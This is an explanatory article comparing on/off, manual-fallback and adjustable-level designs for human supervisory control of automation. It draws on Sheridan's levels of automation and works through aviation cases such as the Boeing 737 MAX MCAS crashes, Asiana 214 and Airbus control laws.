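# Human supervisory control of automation: on/off, manual fallback and adjustable-level designs compared

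## Supervisory control and the three designs

In supervisory control, a person sets an automatic system's goals, watches it work and intervenes from time to time, instead of operating it continuously. Airline pilots do this for most of a flight, as do operators of power stations and chemical plants, and drivers whose cars steer themselves on a motorway. Designers of these systems must decide how control passes between the person and the machine, and their choices fall roughly into three designs. The automation can be simply on or off. It can do the whole task until it fails or reaches its limits, when a person takes over. Or its share of the task can change during operation.

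Much of the vocabulary comes from work on undersea robots in the 1970s. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people could remotely operate vehicles, sensors and mechanical arms to search for and recover objects under water. According to *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011), they thought a fully autonomous robot was out of reach because neither the devices nor the understanding needed to build them existed yet, and they suggested two ways to get part of the benefit anyway. One was supervisory control, in which a person allocates tasks to one or more machines and then monitors them. The other was a scale of levels of automation.

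### What a supervisor does

The term "supervisory control" is based on a comparison with managing staff, which Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) explain in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back a summary of the results. In supervisory control, a computer takes the place of the staff.

In the strict sense of supervisory control, the computer must also close a control loop by acting on the world, measuring the effect through its own sensors and correcting itself, with only general authorisation from the person. A thermostat is a simple example. The broader sense also covers a computer that condenses data into a display, or that expands a brief command into detailed actions without checking the outcome. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that the supervisor sees and acts only through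 the computer, and so may be unable to tell whether it is correcting itself.

The supervisor's work is a cycle of five steps: planning what the computer should do, instructing it, monitoring it and making small adjustments, intervening to bypass the automatic controller when necessary, and learning from the experience to plan better. Monitoring and adjusting alternate at very short intervals, while what the supervisor learns may take a long time to affect the next plan. In Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest example of intervention, a lift operator sees a passenger coming and presses the button that reopens the closing doors. The division of work is more complex in the nuclear power plants they describe, where electronic safeguards respond automatically to extreme abnormalities and operators take the follow-up actions. The operators manage less threatening failures entirely by themselves.

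In all these cases the work is intermittent and depends more on thinking than on hand-eye coordination. The supervisor's knowledge is also incomplete by design, because nobody can follow every event in a complex, partly autonomous system.

### The ten levels

Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* gives the motive for the scale: people tended to think that a system was either automated or not, and the levels were an answer to that. The original table filled three pages, with one column for what the person does, another for what the computer does, and arrows between them. Later authors usually print a condensed list. In plain words it runs as follows:

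1. The computer gives no help; the person makes every decision and takes every action.
2. The computer sets out all the options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer recommends one.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a limited time.
7. The computer acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
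8. The computer acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. The computer acts, and its own program determines whether the person hears about it.
10. The computer does everything and takes no account of the person.

The step from level 5 to level 6 is probably the most important one for a supervisor, because the machine no longer waits for the person to act. A distracted supervisor causes a delay at level 5, but at level 6 the machine goes ahead without review.

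A level number means little without the list it comes from, because some of the changes to the scale's wording over the years affect what a level means. Johnson and colleagues show that at level 6 of the 1978 table, the computer informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it". The condensed list allows only a "restricted time to veto" at that level, which is quite a different demand. The bottom of the scale has changed too. According to *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019), the original scale began with a person who does the whole job up to the point where the computer carries out the decision, so the computer had some part even there. Sheridan (2014), in *Automation as alien*, printed a nine-level version for readers in aviation.

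The title of the 1978 table also limits the scale to "a single elemental decisive step", meaning one decision rather than a whole aircraft or robot. Sheridan and Verplank never intended the scale as guidance for designers, but critics have since faulted it for giving none.

### Four stages, each with its own level

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work of making and carrying out a decision into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying out the action. In air traffic control, radar gathers information by finding and tracking aircraft. Software analyses that information by projecting the aircraft's paths and predicting that two of them will come too close. Another program chooses a turn to keep them apart, and equipment that flies the turn carries out the action.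 Each stage can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, and the level can differ between stages of the same system.

THAAD, a US Army system for intercepting ballistic missiles, shows why it is useful to rate the automation of each function separately. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, describe it as having fairly high automation in gathering information, analysing it and selecting a response, but low automation in carrying the response out, so that a person keeps control over each specific action. A single rating for the whole system, whether high or low, would be misleading. The paper groups gathering and analysing information as information automation, and selecting and carrying out a response as decision automation.

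The level of automation is how much of one function the machine does, from offering advice to acting without asking. The degree of automation, by contrast, ranks whole systems by both their levels and the number of stages automated. Some pairs of systems have no obvious order. If one does more of the analysis and the other does more of the execution, ranking them means judging which stage counts for more.

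### One climb, three designs

Suppose an airliner is cruising at 31,000 feet and air traffic control clears it to climb to 35,000. Its current height, speed and weight determine whether it can reach the new height and how quickly. The next steps are to choose a rate of climb, increase thrust, raise the nose and level off at 35,000 feet.

Under **on/off control** the automation does all of this or none of it. With the automation off, the pilot works out the climb, moves the controls and watches the altimeter. With it on, the pilot enters the new height and the automation does the rest, including levelling off. The pilot can watch the automation and switch it off, but cannot give it only part of the job.

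**Manual fallback** also begins with the automation flying the whole climb. If two airspeed sensors disagree at 33,000 feet, the automation no longer has a reliable speed to work from, so it disconnects with an alarm. The pilots have to notice the alarm, find out what the aircraft is doing, take the controls and steady the aircraft. This transfer of control from the automation to the person is the handover. The takeover time runs from the start of the handover until the person has effective control, and during that time neither the automation nor the person is fully flying the aircraft.

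Bainbridge (1983), in a paper on the ironies of automation, examined automatic control in which the human operator has to take over in abnormal conditions. This arrangement is now familiar from cars. The engineering body SAE sorts vehicles into levels from 0 to 5, a different scale from the ten levels above. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) describes SAE's "conditional automation" as handling all the driving within defined scenarios and returning control to the driver when the situation requires it.

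On/off control and manual fallback can use identical hardware. Under on/off control, a person chooses when to switch the automation on or off and can wait for a quiet moment, whereas manual fallback requires the person to take over whenever the automation fails. Safety then depends on the person being able to take over at that moment. An on/off system that can shut off during a climb, with only the pilot to take over, is in practice a fallback system.

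With **adjustable levels**, the pilots can divide the climb between themselves and the automation. A computer might work out and propose an economical climb, which the pilots approve and leave the automation to fly. If traffic appears above them, they might take back the choice of climb rate while the automation keeps moving the controls. Or the pilot might fly by hand while the automation controls the thrust. The automation is adaptable if people make these changes and adaptive if the machine makes them, for instance because its measurements suggest that the pilot is overloaded. Sheridan wrote in 2014 that aviation used very little adaptive control, and that pilots and controllers were responsible for setting the modes. Other names for adjustable levels include adjustable autonomy, sliding autonomy and dynamic task allocation.

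De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, make a related distinction between trading and sharing control, using terms from the 1978 report. A person and a computer trade control when they do the same task at different times, and share it when they do the task at the same time. On/off control and manual fallback both involve trading control. Adjustable levels can involve trading, sharing or both at once. For example, a car can share control of steering through a wheel that gently pushes against the driver's hands, while trading control of speed through cruise control that keeps the distance to the car in front. According to de Winter and colleagues, a trade can begin with the press of a button, an emergency, a particular location or signs that the driver is distracted.

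### Counting the states

The designs differ a good deal in how much they give a supervisor to keep track of. On/off control has two states. Manual fallback has three: automatic, handing over and manual. For adjustable levels, take the four stages and allow only three levels at each, low, medium and high. Any level at one stage can go with any level at the others, so the choices multiply:

3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations.

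With all ten levels at each of the four stages, there would be 10,000 combinations. The number of possible changes between states also grows. An on/off system has two, from on to off and from off to on. In the system with 81 combinations, changing the level at one stage can turn each combination into eight others (four stages, with two other levels at each), which makes 81 × 8 = 648 possible single-stage changes.

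These figures are upper limits, and real systems permit only some of the combinations. THAAD, as described above, uses one of the 81 (high, high, high, low). A designer may offer the operator three or four sensible settings and rule out the rest. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* formalizes this by defining each level by the set of actions the automation may control, so that the designer can compare a short list of variants.

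In another respect, the count is too low, because two modes can have the same level at every stage and still behave differently. A mode is a state in which the automation follows particular rules and responds to inputs in a particular way. For example, an autopilot can climb by holding a chosen rate of climb or a chosen airspeed, and both are fully automatic. But if the engines cannot supply enough thrust, holding the rate of climb will let the speed drop, while holding the airspeed will let the climb flatten out. A pilot who knows only that "the automation is climbing the aircraft" does not know which to expect.

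Most real systems also mix the designs. An airliner's autopilot has an on/off switch, disconnects when it reaches certain limits, and lets pilots choose a mode and how much to delegate.

### The equipment in the cockpit

Four pieces of equipment do most of this work on an airliner. The autopilot moves the control surfaces on the wings and tail to hold or change the aircraft's heading, height and path. The autothrottle sets the engine thrust to hold a speed in some modes and a fixed thrust in others. The flight management computer stores the planned route, calculates heights and speeds along it, and can send these to the autopilot and autothrottle as targets. Pilots can also dial in targets by hand on a panel just below the windscreen. The flight mode annunciator, a strip of short labels usually along the top of the main flight display, shows which modes are active. When a mode changes, the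 only visible sign may be one abbreviation replacing another, with an outline around the new one for a few seconds.

The autopilot and the autothrottle can work together or separately, and a pilot's action on one can change the mode of the other. Such a change was central to the crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214 at San Francisco in 2013. According to the accident report, which Sheridan quotes, the pilot wanted to descend faster and selected a mode called flight level change, which takes the aircraft towards the altitude set on the panel. That altitude was above the aircraft, so the automation began a climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and moved the thrust levers to idle. This put the autothrottle into HOLD mode, in which it does not control airspeed. Neither the two pilots nor the observer in the cockpit noticed the change. The aircraft lost height and then speed. The crew tried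 to abandon the landing at 100 feet but failed, and the landing gear and rear fuselage struck the sea wall.

The equipment had followed its programmed rules. The accident report listed expectancy, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation as causes. Sheridan accepts that more training in the modes is one answer, but also asks whether some automation is too complex for busy people to understand and use confidently when they need to. A single accident cannot answer that question, especially when fatigue was one of its causes.

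### Where the designs part

FAA's *Automation*, a 2003 chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's human factors design standard, tells designers to keep the number of modes small and to make clear which one is active. Both points matter in comparing the three designs because they affect the risk of mode confusion, which is a mistaken belief about which mode the automation is in or how it will behave. On/off control has a clear advantage over adjustable levels here because it has only two states to confuse.

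The standard also calls for a warning before the automation fails, early enough for the person to adjust, but states that in some cases no such warning is possible. Manual fallback works only if the time left before harm is longer than the person needs to notice the problem, understand it and act. Sheridan gives the example of an air traffic controller who has left the monitoring to software and then receives an alert. The controller has to drop an unrelated task, look at the screen, understand the situation, decide what to do and get a message to the aircraft. Sheridan adds that recovering control can take much longer than designers expect.

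The FAA chapter recommends giving people an active part in the work at every level of automation, on the grounds that they cannot stay aware of a system by passively watching it. A supervisor who no longer follows the task closely enough to take it over well is out of the loop. That supervisor has lost situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Having people do part of a task, as intermediate levels do, is meant to keep them ready to do all of it. But they may also become less attentive when they do less of the work, and experiments are needed to find out whether this happens.

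The same chapter advises against automation that can veto the user's actions with no means of override, except when the user does not have enough time to decide. In those cases, the supervisor has to decide beforehand what the automation may do, within what limits, and whether to switch it on at all.

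## The case for on/off control, and the Boeing 737 MAX

The case for on/off control starts with the fact that an alarmed person can work out very little in a few seconds. A supervisor with only two states to track does not have to identify which part of the automation has failed, or decide which level to lower and by how much, because the remedy for every fault is to switch the automation off and do the task by hand. Responsibility is also clear, because either the person or the machine is doing the task at any moment, and everyone concerned can know which.

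### A button on both control wheels

US airworthiness law has long reflected part of this argument. An older version of the autopilot rule, reproduced in the FAA's *Automatic pilot system* (2022), required that pilots be able to disengage the autopilot "quickly and positively" so that it could not interfere with their control of the aircraft. The current version, 14 CFR 25.1329 (eCFR, *Flight guidance system*), requires a quick-disconnect control on each pilot's control wheel, within easy reach while the pilot is holding the wheel. When the autopilot disengages, a light and a sound distinct from every other cockpit warning must alert both pilots.

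Professional crews learn a simpler version of this principle, which is that only one pilot, human or automatic, should fly the aircraft at a time. AIN's *FAA issues revised autopilot standards* (2006) reports that pilots did not always follow it. In every case that human-factors researchers and US accident investigators had studied, the pilots grabbed the controls and tried to overpower the autopilot. One such struggle caused a 2.3 g pitch upset that hurt four people in the cabin. These cases support the principle, since the danger came from having two controllers at once. They give less support to relying on an off button, because the pilots had one within reach and did not press it. The current rule allows for this by requiring that the autopilot create no hazard when a pilot overpowers it.

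The rule also limits how much disengaging the system may disturb the aircraft. In normal conditions the disturbance must be minor. In rare or abnormal conditions it may be larger, but recovery must not demand exceptional skill, alertness or strength. The cockpit must also display the current mode, and the position of a selector switch is not enough to meet this requirement. The regulators were therefore requiring an off switch for a system with many modes, and they knew that using it could leave the pilots with an aircraft that was hard to fly.

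### The stop button in European law

The European Union's AI Act extends the idea to software used in fields such as recruitment. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing a "high-risk" AI system must be able to disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

These duties do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, extended the deadlines, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) explains. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. According to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*, the Act no longer applies directly to machinery, but the Commission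 can set requirements under the separate machinery law.

The important words in Article 14 are "safe state", because a stop button cannot create one where none exists. A program that ranks job applications has an obvious safe state, since someone can stop it and read the applications the next day. Stock exchanges halt trading on a similar assumption.

### Google takes away the steering wheel

Google's self-driving car project, later renamed Waymo, adopted an all-or-nothing design in which the person does none of the driving. Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) describes the trial that led to this design. From autumn 2012, employees from outside the project commuted in Lexus cars, merging onto the freeway themselves and then switching on the self-driving feature. They signed forms promising to pay attention the whole time, and they knew cameras were filming them.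 One man still turned round at 65 miles per hour to search the back seat for his laptop so that he could charge his phone.

The company explained that people trust a technology very quickly once they see it work, and then find it hard to switch in and out of the task. It considered features to keep drivers engaged, but it also knew of research on how long drivers take to resume control. In one study, they needed five to eight seconds to do so safely. In another, some took up to 17 seconds, during which a car at 65 miles per hour travels almost 500 metres. John Krafcik, Waymo's chief executive, later told reporters that taking over was hard because the drivers had "lost contextual awareness" (quoted in DSHR's Blog, 2026).

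Google's 2014 prototype had no steering wheel, according to Nautilus' *Your Robot Car Should Ignore You*. By 2017, passengers in the company's Chrysler vans could end a trip without having to drive. The vans had two controls for passengers, one to start the ride and one to ask the van to pull over, according to AutoTrader.ca's *Waymo drops assisted driving after testers found napping* (2017).

This evidence is fairly weak. It comes from one company's volunteers, the company did not publish how often they looked away, and it also wanted driverless cars to serve people who cannot drive. But the argument does not depend much on the numbers. If people stop watching when the machine drives well, a design that does not need them to watch is safer, provided the machine can handle its own failures by stopping.

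An airliner in flight has no equivalent of pulling over. Whatever the crew switch off, somebody still has to fly the aircraft.

### What MCAS did

Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018 with 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 hit the ground near Ejere on 10 March 2019 with 157. On both flights, a program called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from one sensor.

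MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. An electric motor can change the stabiliser's angle, which is called trimming, and this sets the attitude the aircraft will hold without effort from the pilot. The control column moves the elevators, hinged panels on the back edge of the stabiliser. If the stabiliser is badly set, a pilot can hold the nose up only by pulling continuously on the column.

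Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines and their housings tended to pitch the nose up at high angles of attack. (The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, and if it becomes too large the wing stalls.) The US National Transportation Safety Board describes the original software in NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019):

1. MCAS became active only when the autopilot was off and the flaps were fully retracted.
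2. If the angle of attack, as measured by a single sensor, passed a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser towards nose-down. On the accident flights a full movement lasted about nine or ten seconds.
3. When the reading fell below the threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser back.
4. A pilot could stop or reverse the movement at any time with the trim switches on the control wheel.
5. If the reading was still high five seconds after the pilot released those switches, MCAS started again.

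With the sensor stuck on a false high reading, step 3 never came, and each correction by the pilot only started another five-second wait.

The autopilot's quick-disconnect button could not stop MCAS, because MCAS ran only when the autopilot was off. The pilots could stop it with a pair of stabiliser cutout switches on the console between them. These disconnected the trim motor from both the automatic systems and the pilots' own electric trim switches, so the crew could then move the stabiliser only by turning a wheel by hand.

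### The pilots Boeing assumed

Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS acted when it should not. Its safety assessment assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement, counter it with the normal controls, trim away the extra force at once and follow a memorised procedure if the problem continued. That procedure, for a "runaway stabiliser", was to hold the column firmly, disengage the autopilot and autothrottle, move the switches to cutout and trim by hand. According to ThePrint, Boeing expected pilots to recognise the problem within one second and react within three more.

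These assumptions followed FAA guidance, and Boeing had pilots test them in a simulator. But the test moved the stabiliser without reproducing the false sensor reading that would cause the movement in a real failure, so the pilots did not face the other alerts that reading sets off. Boeing classed the hazard as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports the Indonesian investigators' finding that a higher class would have led to a more rigorous analysis, which might have exposed the design's problems.

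In effect, the assessment relied on the pilots as the safeguard who would switch MCAS off. The NTSB concluded that the assessment had not accounted for how several simultaneous alerts affect pilots' responses, and asked the FAA to require manufacturers to consider all the alerts a failure can produce.

### Lion Air: one crew finds the switch and the next does not

The same aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, and landed safely. A false reading from the left sensor made the captain's control column vibrate, which warns of a stall, and the two pilots' displays disagreed about speed and height. After the flaps were retracted, MCAS began to push the nose down. A third pilot was in the cockpit, and Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 Max design* (2019) describes his presence as apparently crucial in helping the crew to stay calm and troubleshoot.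 After the three discussed the problem, the captain moved the switches to cutout. He then turned the power back on, saw the nose-down movement return, and cut the power again, this time permanently. According to ThePrint, the crew took three minutes and 40 seconds to recognise and halt MCAS.

They flew on to Jakarta, trimming by hand. The captain reported the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light about the feel of the controls. He did not mention the vibrating column, the nose-down trimming or the cutout switches, so the next crew did not learn what had saved the flight.

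*Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, follows flight 610 second by second. MCAS first acted for about ten seconds when the flaps retracted. The crew extended the flaps again, which kept MCAS inactive, and then retracted them. Over the next six minutes MCAS acted more than 20 times. The captain trimmed back after each movement and mostly kept the stabiliser between about 4.5 and 6.3 on the cockpit scale, where lower numbers mean more nose-down. Meanwhile the first officer was answering air traffic control and looking for the Airspeed Unreliable checklist, which he could not find at first. That checklist addressed one symptom of the bad sensor but not the stabiliser.

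The captain then asked the first officer to take over. At the next activation, MCAS moved the stabiliser from 5.4 units to 3.4, and the first officer responded with one second of nose-up trim, whereas the captain had usually given several seconds. Within 50 seconds the stabiliser was at 0.3 units and the first officer was pulling with a force of 93 pounds. Neither pilot used the cutout switches.

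### Ethiopian Airlines: the switch works and the aircraft still crashes

The crew of flight 302 had information that the Lion Air crews lacked. In an emergency directive on 7 November 2018, the FAA had described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and told pilots to move the switches to cutout and leave them there for the rest of the flight. Regulators, including Ethiopia's, ordered airlines to pass on written instructions but required no formal training, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*.

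Soon after take-off the left sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees more than the right one. The captain tried twice to engage the autopilot and got a disconnect warning each time. The third attempt succeeded, but the autopilot was using the same false data and lowered the nose to gain speed the aircraft did not need. It disconnected itself after 32 seconds. The flaps were almost retracted by then, so with the autopilot off, MCAS could soon activate. The times and stabiliser positions below come from the *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) by Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau. At take-off the stabiliser had been at 5.6 units.

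| Time (UTC) | Event | Stabiliser afterwards (units) |
|---|---|---|
| 05:39:56 | Autopilot disconnects | 4.6 |
| 05:40:00 | MCAS acts for nine seconds | 2.1 |
| 05:40:14 | Captain trims nose-up for about two seconds | 2.3 |
| 05:40:22 | MCAS acts again; captain interrupts it with nine seconds of nose-up trim | 2.3 |
| 05:40:38 | Crew move the switches to cutout | 2.3 |
| 05:40:43 | MCAS commands nose-down a third time; nothing moves | 2.3 |
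| 05:43:11 | Switches are back on; crew make two very short nose-up inputs | 2.3 |
| 05:43:21 | MCAS acts for five seconds | 1.0 |

The first officer, who had 361 flying hours in total, suggested using the cutout switches. The crew used them 38 seconds after MCAS first acted, which was far slower than Boeing's figure of four seconds but nearly six times as fast as the Lion Air crew who survived. The switches worked as intended, since the third MCAS command had no effect.

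However, they froze the stabiliser where MCAS had left it, at 2.3 units. To keep the nose up, the pilots had to pull with an average force of 94 pounds (about 43 kilograms) for two and a half minutes. When only one of them pulled, the nose dropped. The thrust stayed near its take-off setting, and the speed rose from 332 knots to about 367, above the limit of 340. Aerodynamic forces grow roughly with the square of airspeed, so this increase alone made them about a fifth stronger. The first officer tried to trim by hand and reported that it was not working. FlightGlobal's *Ethiopian crew struggled with manual trim at overspeed* suggests that the excessive speed may have contributed.

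Turning the switches off stopped MCAS but also disabled the electric motor that could have reversed its effect. The pilots turned the power back on, presumably to get that motor back, and tried once more to engage the autopilot. Their two trim inputs were too short to make a difference. MCAS acted again ten seconds later, and the recordings ended 23 seconds after that, with the aircraft diving at about 500 knots.

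Investigators disagree about whether the crew could have recovered. Ethiopian investigators called the dive "unrecoverable" in their report and blamed MCAS. *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (AviationPros, 2023) describes how US and French investigators criticised that report for neglecting the crew's part. According to the NTSB, the pilots were expected under the instructions to counter MCAS with nose-up electric trim, and if they had done so properly, the forces would have stayed controllable even after cutout (AIN, 2022). The NTSB also faulted the Ethiopian report for not examining whether the crew understood how speed affects those forces.

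Neither view supports the simple case for an off switch. If the Ethiopian investigators are right, the switch came too late to save the flight. If the NTSB is right, the crew could have survived, but only by trimming first, then cutting off the motor, and keeping the speed down throughout. The appeal of an off switch was that crews would not have to remember a sequence of steps like this.

### Three conditions for an off switch

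An off switch protects people only if the operator recognises the fault, the switch isolates the faulty function, and the system is manageable once it is off. The crew of the Lion Air flight that crashed did not meet the first condition. They knew that something was badly wrong, but not that it was a fault the cutout switches could stop. The Ethiopian crew did recognise the fault, but the second condition was only partly met, because the switches that stopped MCAS also disabled a working function that they needed. The third condition was not met at all, as the crew could not manage the system once it was off.

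The conditions conflict. A single switch for everything needs almost no diagnosis, but it leaves the person with the whole task, perhaps at the worst moment. A separate switch for each function leaves more of the automation running, but the person has to choose the right one. The 737 had separate disconnects for the autopilot, the autothrottle and the trim motor, so its pilots did not get the simplicity that makes on/off control attractive. Google's passengers did get it, because they could ask the van to pull over without knowing what was wrong with it, and a van stopped at the roadside needs no driver.

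### Was MCAS the wrong test?

A defender of on/off control can fairly reply that the accidents show the danger of a hidden function. MCAS had no on switch and no display showing when it was active. It started by itself when the pilots believed they were flying by hand, which breaks the rule that only one pilot should fly at a time. Boeing had not told the pilots about it either. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* lists, among the Ethiopian report's contributing factors, that Boeing's training on the differences between the MAX and earlier 737s did not cover MCAS.

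The list also includes a missing alert. An "AOA DISAGREE" message should have appeared when the two angle-of-attack sensors differed by ten degrees or more, but a software error tied it to an optional display that only about 20% of airlines had bought. Ethiopian Airlines had not bought it. Boeing found the error in 2017, judged that it did not affect safety and planned to correct it in 2020. The alert would have pointed to the sensor, but it might not have helped much, because its checklist at the time gave the pilots no action to take.

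The reply is convincing for Lion Air, whose pilots could hardly recognise a fault in a system they had never heard of. It is weaker for flight 302, whose crew had the directive and used the right switches within a minute. The defender's best answer is that the switches were badly designed. A switch for MCAS alone would have left the electric trim working, and the crew could probably have used it to bring the stabiliser back. That would have met the second condition and made the third much easier to meet. But pilots would have had one more switch to pick out while alarms were sounding.

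Boeing's redesign mostly changed the software rather than the switch, so that crews would be less likely to need the switch. GlobalSpec's *Human error, lax reporting and MCAS all contributed to fatal Boeing crash* quotes the company's statement that MCAS now compares both sensors before it activates. In its review of the aircraft's return to service, the FAA (2022) lists two further safety issues: MCAS's repeated commands and how far it could move the stabiliser. The revised software acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and it cannot move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counter with the column alone. The checklist for disagreeing sensors previously required no action from the pilots, but it now directs them to the checklist for unreliable airspeed.

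## The case for manual fallback, and the skill it requires

Boeing relied on pilots as a backup in its safety assessment of MCAS but had done little to prepare them for that role. Manual fallback makes that role explicit and requires people trained for it.

### Why keep a person in reserve

The first part of the case is that automation handles routine work better than people do. *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin from the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), says automation makes routine procedures more precise and timely and reduces opportunities for error. Airbus' *Safety innovation 7* (2023) reports an 89% fall in loss-of-control accidents for the latest generations of airliners, whose software keeps them within safe limits of speed and attitude. These aircraft are also newer in other ways, so the software probably does not explain the whole fall.

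The second part concerns faults that no designer foresaw. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* points out that written procedures cannot cover every possibility, so the operator has to fill the gaps. She also concludes that people can be impressive problem solvers when they have enough time. For example, the Lion Air crew who landed safely had never heard of MCAS, but they talked through the symptoms, cut the power to the trim motor, restored it to see whether the movement came back, and then cut it for good.

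Aviation authorities and pilots' associations hold this view firmly. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), which advises US airlines, states that pilots must be able to fly by hand at any time, even for an entire flight. *Crew Awareness of and Authority over Systems Affecting Flight Path and Energy* (2025), from the international pilots' federation IFALPA, says pilots should know the status of these systems at all times and be able to take full control. Ewing's *Union Urges ‘Back-to-Basics’ Approach to Pilot Skills* reports that ALPA, a US pilots' union, wants its members to hand-fly regularly throughout their careers. ALPA also campaigns against single-pilot airliners, so it has an interest in the answer, though that does not make its argument wrong.

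The case for manual fallback depends on how easily a process can be stopped and how quickly its failures develop. Bainbridge advises shutting a process down automatically if stopping is simple and cheap. If a failure can develop within seconds, as in a pressurised-water nuclear reactor, she wants a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she would not build the plant. People are useful as a fallback when a process cannot simply stop but they have a few minutes to work out what is happening. This is often true of an aircraft at cruising height and may be true of parts of an electric power network. Bainbridge cites such networks as highly automated systems that still need people to supervise and adjust them.

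### Abrupt, warned and staged handovers

When automation disconnects abruptly, the person gets the whole task back at once. This happened on Air France flight 447 in 2009, when ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot and autothrottle disconnected. The crew may be surprised, but at least they know that something has failed. Bainbridge warns that automatic control can hide a developing fault by correcting for it until the trend is beyond control. She therefore argues that automatic systems "should fail obviously", and that graceful degradation, usually considered a virtue, is a problem for whoever is monitoring.

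Advance warning of a handover is meant to prevent the surprise. *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, by Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg, gives an example from air traffic control. Two aircraft are on course to pass closer than the minimum of five nautical miles. The most efficient solution is to turn one slightly right, but that would take it too close to airspace that another controller manages, and the automation has no authority to ask that controller for permission. A left turn would avoid the problem but lengthen the flight. The automation presents the choice to its own controller early enough for either turn to work, and at a time that fits the controller's other tasks. The controller makes this one decision, and the automation carries it out.

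The design is attractive because the controller in this example never has to take over the traffic. But the automation is imaginary and the traffic was scripted, so the example does not show that real controllers would cope better. Advance warning also depends on the automation detecting its own limit in time. Barshi (2024), in *In, On, and Out of the Loop*, makes the more modest request that displays show the current state, any change about to happen, and any missing condition that will prevent an expected change.

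In a staged loss, the automation withdraws a part at a time. Airbus airliners have the best-known version.

### Airbus's control laws

On a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers turn the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces, following a set of rules called a control law. In Airbus's normal law, the pilot pulls the stick back to request a load factor, a force measured in multiples of gravity, rather than to set the elevator angle directly. The computers then move the surfaces to produce that load factor. If the pilot releases the stick in level flight, the aircraft stays level and trims itself.

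Normal law also prevents the pilot from exceeding certain limits. SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws* describes how the A330 loses these protections as failures accumulate:

| Control law | Examples of causes | Protections |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | No relevant failure | Limits on angle of attack, speed, pitch, bank and load factor, plus low-energy protection |
| Alternate 1 | A fault in one elevator or one air-data unit | Keeps the bank and load-factor limits; loses pitch, low-energy and automatic stall protection; high-speed protection works in a different form |
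| Alternate 2 | Both engines stop, or two air-data units fail | Keeps the load-factor limit; also loses the bank limit, and in some cases high-speed protection |
| Direct | All three primary flight computers fail | None; the autopilot and automatic trim are also unavailable |

A mechanical backup below direct law covers a temporary loss of all electrical power. The pilots use the stabiliser trim and the rudder pedals to keep the aircraft level while they restore the computers.

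Airbus states that the protections survive any single system failure. That is hard to reconcile with SKYbrary's account, in which a fault in one elevator is enough to disable pitch protection.

The staged design keeps pilots from losing everything because of one fault, but the same action can have different results under different laws. In normal law, if a frightened pilot pulls the stick fully back, the computers will hold the wing just short of a stall. In alternate law, the pilot gets a stall warning but no automatic protection, and has to recover conventionally. The change also tends to come when something else has gone wrong. On flight 447, as the Flight Safety Foundation recounts, the aircraft dropped to a less protected law just as the autopilot disconnected, so the crew faced both a staged loss and an abrupt one.

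### Hard limits and soft limits

The A330's limits in normal law are hard. The aircraft will not pitch beyond 30 degrees nose-up or 15 degrees nose-down, or bank beyond 67 degrees, however far the pilot moves the stick. The Boeing 777 has soft limits. The controls become heavier and warnings appear as the pilot approaches the edge of the normal range, but a pilot who keeps pushing or pulling can exceed the limits. A 777 pilot can also override the autopilot by moving the controls, which disengages it, or select the aircraft's direct mode with a switch.

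Hard limits are better in an emergency when the pilot needs the aircraft's maximum safe performance and has no time to judge where that maximum is. Soft limits are better if the designers set the limit wrongly for some rare situation, or if the computers have false data. Airbus's staged laws partly address the problem of false data, because certain sensor failures remove the protections that depend on those sensors. IFALPA's demand for full control is more compatible with Boeing's approach.

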